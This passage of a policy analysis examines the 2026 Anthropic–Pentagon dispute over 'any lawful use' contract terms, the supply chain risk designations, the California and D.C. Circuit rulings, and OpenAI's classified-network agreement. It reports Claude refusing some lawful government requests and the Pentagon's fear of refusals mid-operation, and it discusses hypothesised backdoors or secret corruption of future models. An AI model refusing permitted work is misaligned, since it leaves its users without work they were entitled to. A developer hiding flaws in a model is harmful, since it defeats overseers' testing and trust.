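Other proposals are milder. Representative Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed nonbinding guidance for contractors on insider threats. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a program for reporting AI incidents, though the law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, found it unclear who would have to report. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) instead calls for a study of whether the Pentagon should lead its own secure project to build artificial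 general intelligence, the kind of state-run effort that Cheng and Katzke thought unlikely.

### How much a clearance can change

A lab that loses its clearance has little chance of getting it back in court. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. The Court said no one has a right to a clearance, and it left the executive branch to predict who might endanger secrets.

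*Egan* concerned one worker and an administrative board, but judges have widely applied its reasoning to their own review of clearance decisions. A company could still argue that officials had skipped required procedures or violated the Constitution, but it would have much more trouble disputing a finding that it was an "unacceptable risk". Anthropic won its August 2026 ruling against the supply chain risk designation partly because Congress had defined that kind of risk in a statute, so the court could compare the Pentagon's reasons with the definition.

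Presidents can also use clearances to punish. In April 2025, Trump ordered the government to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was an executive. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business.

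A frontier lab can limit its exposure in the same way, by keeping classified work in a small unit or a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. Losing the clearance would then end that unit's work without affecting the commercial business. This protection weakens as classified work grows, or if standards like those in section 1513 extend to the systems where a lab trains all its models.

Secrecy can also change how a lab makes decisions. Cleared executives may delay a product because of something they heard in a briefing and be unable to tell uncleared colleagues or directors why. Employees also lose influence. Google's employees could object to Project Maven because they knew about it, but few would learn of a similar project inside a cleared unit.

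Much of what the government asks for would benefit a lab anyway. Stolen weights could give a competitor the results of years of expensive work, so a lab that tightens its security on the Pentagon's advice may have done so without being asked. Leverage, in Emerson's sense, covers only the measures that a lab would otherwise resist, such as cutting its own researchers' access to a model even though this would slow their work.

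Officials could have threatened to revoke Anthropic's clearance when they fell out with the company. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened it with the designation and the Defense Production Act at a meeting on February 24, 2026, according to the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted. Revoking the clearance would have done Anthropic little harm beyond the loss of its contract. It would also have hurt the Pentagon, which was still using Claude and could not quickly vet a new lab if 18 months is typical. This delay makes each cleared lab more valuable to the military, but that advantage shrinks as competitors are cleared.

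## Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth made his threats after months of negotiation over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not permit. The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws mostly on uncontested facts.

Anthropic has supplied the military since June 2024. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company says it was the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

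Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

### Limits that existed only on paper

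Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because its role ended when it handed a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The district court found that after the handover, the company could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

Anthropic also could not secretly change a Claude model after deployment. The model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the new model on prompts that resemble the planned uses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

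A developer can still influence a model's behavior through training, which may lead the model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But testing would probably reveal such refusals, and Anthropic could not switch them on during an operation.

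The two limits therefore depended on users keeping a promise. Anthropic would learn of a violation only if someone reported it, and could then sue or decline to supply its next model. The wording still mattered to the Pentagon because the contractors that ran Claude for the military had agreed to the policy, so a forbidden use could have put them in breach of contract.

### The January memorandum and the emails

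In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that favored "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". Pentagon negotiators could previously have conceded the term in a single deal, but after the memorandum an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's written instructions and given other labs a reason to ask for one.

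Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as a judgment about the models' behavior and "failure modes", and said he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

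Michael later cited two incidents as evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or had moral doubts about the job itself. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

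The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, if Michael described the December proposal correctly, the Pentagon had reason to worry. Allowing exceptions by telephone is more flexible than a flat ban, but an officer who needed one urgently would have to reach a company executive and get approval.

The dispute was also becoming public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael later cited Anthropic's public statements as one reason he called the company a risk.

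### Two threats that pull against each other

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and that would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure.

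He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Excluding a supplier because the military is thought to be safer without its product is hard to reconcile with compelling it to supply that product because the military is thought to need it. If Hegseth feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, forcing the company to keep providing them would have increased the danger.

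The threats would be consistent if the danger were dependence on a single supplier. An army that doubts whether the only manufacturer of a vital part will keep delivering has reason to secure the supply now and look for a replacement. But Anthropic was offering to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms, or to help with a handover. And if the Pentagon really had many other vendors, it had little need to compel Anthropic.

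The threats also weakened each other as bargaining moves. In Emerson's terms, a buyer that threatens to compel a sale shows how much it depends on the product, which makes its threat to stop buying less believable.

On February 26, Amodei said publicly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Lawfare observed that by the next day the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling Anthropic and chosen the designation and a government-wide ban instead.

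### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic replied the same day that a designation could legally affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded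 that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in statute.

The formal designations followed on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each invoking a different law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One law covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

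Anthropic sued on March 9 in a federal court in California and in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive a copy of the Pentagon's written determination under the 2018 act until March 19. The California court ruled against one designation in August, and the appeals court upheld the other in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

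In the California case, the Pentagon's reasoning rested on a four-page memo that Michael had written on March 2. He argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later stopped relying on the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of the model.

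Michael seems to have still wanted a deal with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, he sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, the press published an internal post in which Amodei had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement on February 27. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the post's tone and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition required, so that troops would not lose the tool during "major combat operations".

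On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. That is a long time to keep using software from a company suspected of sabotage, though removing it from live operations overnight could also have been dangerous. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

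Civilian agencies moved much faster, as the record in the California case shows.

| Agency | Response to the president's order |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
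| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model |
| Treasury | Announced an end to all use on March 2 and removed the models that week |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
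| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools |

The Federal Housing Finance Agency also ended its use of Claude. The Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department withdrew at least some access. Many of these offices had no part in surveillance or weapons. They acted quickly, which suggests that they depended on Claude much less than the military did, although an agency can quickly block a product without having replaced it.

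On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation at issue in that case, but did not require any agency to resume using Claude. In April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense.

### The commercial damage

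Anthropic's executives described the harm in court filings, which Reuters summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public sector business, expected it to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. If defense contractors also left, he thought more than $500 million in expected annual public sector revenue could shrink substantially or disappear. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao estimated that revenue from contractors and other companies dependent on the Pentagon could fall by 50 to 100 percent. He put the possible loss across the whole business in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

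The losses already incurred were smaller. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said that one partner had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in anticipated revenue. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Much of this damage seems to have come from fear, since the formal designations did not restrict a bank's ordinary use of Claude.

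Anthropic had reason to present the harm as large because it was asking a court for emergency relief. Rao's estimate of billions also depended on how many customers would adopt the broadest reading of Hegseth's post.

The direct losses appear small compared with the company's later revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $150 million in less than a day. Nolan's growth figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, and at that rate $150 million would have taken about three days.

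But this growth does not show that the threatened measures were harmless. The injunction blocked the broadest of them within a month, so the district court gave little weight to the company's later success. The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force while Anthropic grew. The company could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it is unknown whether it could have survived a boycott by every company that sells to the military.

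Anthropic still treated its dispute with the Pentagon as a risk as it prepared to go public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Nolan lists possible nationalization alongside the dispute among the company's political risks.

Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated November 17, nevertheless proposed offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. By then the appeals court had upheld one of the designations.

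### Who should decide

The government can make its best argument without claiming that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief on the government's side in the appeals court, argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, may create an operational risk without intending harm. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they have no such power over a software company. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, commanders would also have to track which program they could use for which lawful task. Lawfare questioned the government's specific actions but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude did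 raise some concerns about the vendor's reliability.

"Veto" is too strong a word for a condition that the buyer knows in advance and the seller cannot enforce by technical means. The Pentagon could read the two limits before it signed and buy another model if it disliked them. The word is more accurate when no other model is good enough, because the supplier's terms then restrict what the military can do in practice.

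Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. A developer that has trained and tested a model knows many of the ways it fails, and may reasonably refuse to supply it for a task where a failure could kill the wrong people. The Pentagon can answer that it tests models too and is the better judge of acceptable risk in war. Anthropic's objection is also partly temporary, since the company said only that today's models were not reliable enough.

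Anthropic's public statement opposes mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights, though Amodei also raised a worry about reliability. A letter from defense and AI leaders, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the Fourth Amendment and American treaty obligations in support of the prohibition, but concedes that Congress needs to close loopholes. An "any lawful use" clause already excludes anything the law forbids, so the dispute was over what those loopholes allow. The government has the better argument that Congress, not a company, should decide what the law allows, but that does not mean a company must help with everything Congress has not yet prohibited.

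These principles can coexist, since the Pentagon may refuse to buy a model that comes with conditions and a developer may insist on them. Hegseth could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the handover. By punishing the refusal as well, he made refusing riskier for other companies, because any lab that rejected the clause after February 2026 could lose more than its Pentagon contract. The letter's signers worried about the signal this sent across the technology industry.

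## How the courts ruled on Anthropic's designation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go to a particular court. The company challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, along with the president's order and Hegseth's post, in a federal trial court in California. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may review the exclusion. The two courts reached opposite results within a month of each other, on largely the same events.

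### What each statute requires

Congress enacted what became section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 lists similar acts, but it covers risks posed by "any person" and uses the word "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

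| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
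| Notice | The secretary must notify Congress | The agency must first notify the supplier and let it respond, unless the need is urgent |
| What the Pentagon may exclude | The supplier's products from purchases for national security systems | The supplier from Pentagon contracts, and from subcontracts to perform Pentagon work |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Section 3252 gives the secretary no power to shut a company out of other agencies.

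### Judge Lin's order of August 27

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had temporarily blocked the measures in March. Her 59-page final order decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

By then the government had abandoned Michael's claim that Anthropic could use "backdoors" to interfere with Claude during an operation. His memo had named no technical means of doing so, and the government offered nothing to rebut declarations from two Anthropic executives. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. But it still feared that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Any lab could in principle do that, so the government had to explain why it distrusted Anthropic in particular, and it did so partly by citing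 what the company had told the press.

That explanation helped Anthropic prove retaliation under the First Amendment. Under the test Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same even without the speech.

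The government argued that a contract dispute involves no speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated bargaining over public employees' benefits as a matter of great public concern. She relied on the officials' own words to establish their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo counted the company's press statements as a source of risk. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before beginning the formal process. But the private negotiations had stayed respectful and continued into March.

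Lin also turned one of the government's arguments against it. If the Pentagon feared secret tampering regardless of the contract's terms, signing would not have removed that fear, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain the designation. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic the chance to avoid the designation by signing. If he meant it, the refusal did matter to him, and the fear of tampering probably mattered much less.

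Courts usually give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors, under a balancing test from *Pickering* (1968). Lin thought this test did not apply. She reasoned that a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond deciding whom to hire, and that making a public example of a company is a way of deterring others. She held that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because the measures were much broader than a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify. When she had asked at the hearing whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer had been "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

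The second constitutional problem was the lack of notice. The Fifth Amendment protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The government must give notice and a chance to object before it acts, except in an emergency, and Lin found no emergency. She also thought a hearing would have been useful, because Anthropic could readily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's access to deployed models.

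Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The designation had labeled an American company an "adversary" of the United States, which Lin found inconsistent with how officials behaved. They had talked of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, pursued a contract after the designation, and later discussed working together on the Mythos model. She also noted that section 3252 does not provide the advance hearing that contractors ordinarily get before the government bars them, presumably because Congress was thinking mainly of foreign actors without due process rights.

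The record did not show that the Pentagon had considered any less intrusive measure, which the law requires before an exclusion. The government conceded procedural errors, and Lin held that they were not harmless.

Anthropic won almost all of its case. Lin granted a permanent injunction and canceled Hegseth's actions, according to Gellis and Masnick in *supply chain risk*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the court ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the ban. The order also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

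Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he thought she gave too little weight to operational uncertainty, which was central to the D.C. Circuit's decision a month later.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 25

Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had already declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. In their April 8 order, quoted in a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, and lawyers argued it on May 19. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not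 buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on grounds that did not depend on a backdoor or a saboteur. His reasoning in the D.C. Circuit opinion began with how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a constitution, a written set of principles on matters such as individual privacy and political freedom. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. He wrote that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

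The practical worry is reasonable, because an officer whose software refuses a lawful order during an operation is in trouble, whatever the maker's motives. But the incidents Lin examined are weaker evidence than the opinion suggests. Anthropic had helped fix the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the military use its executive had asked about.

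Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its judgment, and he thought national security called for "more deference". That helps explain how he could accept an account of the risk that Lin found very weak.

The reliability argument also applies to labs other than Anthropic. They too train their models to refuse some requests. A lab could sign an "any lawful use" clause, which would settle what the military may ask for, and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests. Anthropic differed from the other labs in refusing to give up the contractual limits.

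### "Manipulate" and "deny"

To uphold the exclusion, the majority had to find that Anthropic's conduct met the statute's definition of risk. Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress had written it for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected this argument, and Katsas wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a company that designs its model to decline a task has manipulated the product to deny a function.

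Henderson dissented on this point alone. Using the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would be certain to manipulate the product, and so would automatically count as a risk.

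Henderson's reading of the text seems the better one. The list of acts opens with sabotage, and "otherwise manipulate" reads most naturally as a catch-all for conduct of the same kind. The dictionary definition hardly limits what the term covers, because every software maker designs its product to do some things and not others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The text also gives the other reading some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others might not require malice.

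Even if the majority's definition is met, the Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. How much those conditions protect a supplier depends on how closely judges examine the Pentagon's findings.

### Why the judges disagreed about retaliation

Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion harmed the company, but he disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded it. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract in July 2025. Officials had also kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when Anthropic definitively refused the clause. Katsas disapproved of the insults in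 Hegseth's post, but read it as essentially a complaint about a contract.

Lin had concluded that, in the same weeks, officials punished a company for refusing in public. The two judges disagreed partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway once Anthropic had shown a substantial improper motive. That difference can decide a case in which officials are angry about both a refusal and the publicity around it.

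The two courts were also judging different measures. A failed negotiation is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to remove a supplier from its own systems, but a poor reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to forbid a military supplier from any dealings with Anthropic. Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and the majority considered a hearing afterwards sufficient. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, Anthropic received the government's decision on reconsideration in early June, three months after the exclusion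 began.

### Which prohibitions still apply

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal measures. Lin's order blocks the president's government-wide ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. Civilian agencies may use Claude again but are not required to, and companies that sell to the military may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Anthropic's victory in California did little to restore its military business because this exclusion covers at least as much Pentagon work as the one Anthropic defeated there.

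It is less clear what a contractor may do with Claude in its own offices. During the California case, Wiley Connect reports, the Justice Department gave assurances that under the section 3252 designation, contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general license as a tool for writing software for a national security system. But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin canceled, and the Pentagon may read section 4713 more broadly.

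Cautious companies may act before the question is settled. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that can switch to another model cheaply has little reason to risk a defense contract by staying with Anthropic, so the exclusion could drive away customers who are legally free to stay.

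### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

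The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument about the text that they could use. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges suspend or overturn it.

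The government's known appeal in the California case predates the August order. On April 2, it appealed the temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay. The court paused that appeal at both sides' request to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A permanent injunction has since replaced the temporary one, so the government would have to challenge the August judgment to revive the broader measures.

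### What other suppliers could face

Suppose a company sells mapping software under a license that forbids tracking individual Americans, and it refuses the Pentagon's request to remove that restriction. Lin's reading of section 3252 would let the Pentagon cancel the contract and buy from someone else, but not designate the company, because refusing a term does not make it an adversary. The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 would also let the Pentagon shut the company out of other contractors' Pentagon work and formally label it a security risk, if the Pentagon found the exclusion necessary.

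The best argument for the broader power is that it reaches subcontractors. A military that stops buying Claude directly could still depend on it through a contractor's product, and the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing what runs on its systems. But the Pentagon can also address this contract by contract. The Justice Department told Lin that the Pentagon could direct its contractors not to use Claude even where the designation did not apply. That looks very much like a less intrusive measure, and it would not require officials to call the supplier a danger to the country.

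The trade associations worry about uncertainty as well as exclusion. In a brief quoted in Lin's order, several of them described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies with no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". Technology groups, including TechNet and CCIA, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). After the ruling, CCIA argued that the majority had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool and undermined companies' freedom to set their own commercial terms.

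These groups represent companies that want to sell to the government on their standard licenses, so they have an interest in a narrow reading. Their fears also go somewhat beyond the decision. Section 4713 covers information technology, not every product the military buys, and the majority relied on specific doubts about whether Claude would work in operations. The Pentagon would find it much harder to present a limit on the number of users, for example, as a threat to national security. Still, a supplier would have to argue this before judges who defer to the Pentagon's assessment of the danger.

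The D.C. Circuit's ruling will also probably matter more than Lin's for the next supplier. Every challenge to a section 4713 exclusion goes to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's interpretation will govern future cases unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other judges don't have to follow Lin's ruling, because she sits on a district court. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to rely on section 4713 alone next time.

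Lin's First Amendment reasoning would be less helpful to a supplier that refuses quietly, because it protects public criticism more clearly than a private bargaining position. Officials could also make retaliation harder to prove by giving notice first, writing a sober explanation of the military risk, and not posting their opinions of the company on social media.

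## What the other companies signed for classified networks

OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours. On February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline expired, it amended its 2025 prototype agreement to let the Pentagon run OpenAI's models on classified networks. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added one of its own.

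### OpenAI's limits on paper

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI published excerpts from the contract but not the whole text.

The excerpt on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the military from letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could widen what the contract allows without asking OpenAI or Congress. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on Pentagon policy.

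The surveillance limit in OpenAI's contract changed within days. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the Fourth Amendment and other existing authorities. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced on March 2 that the contract would also bar any intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed to the new language but not yet signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

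The sentence on purchased data is the part of the published text most likely to restrict the Pentagon beyond existing law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that having AI analyze enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought Americans' location records without a warrant, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

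But several qualifications weaken the promise. The new language begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" conduct. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that the military might collect information about Americans while doing something else and argue that the collection was not intentional. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not even count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the new language does leave that word undefined.

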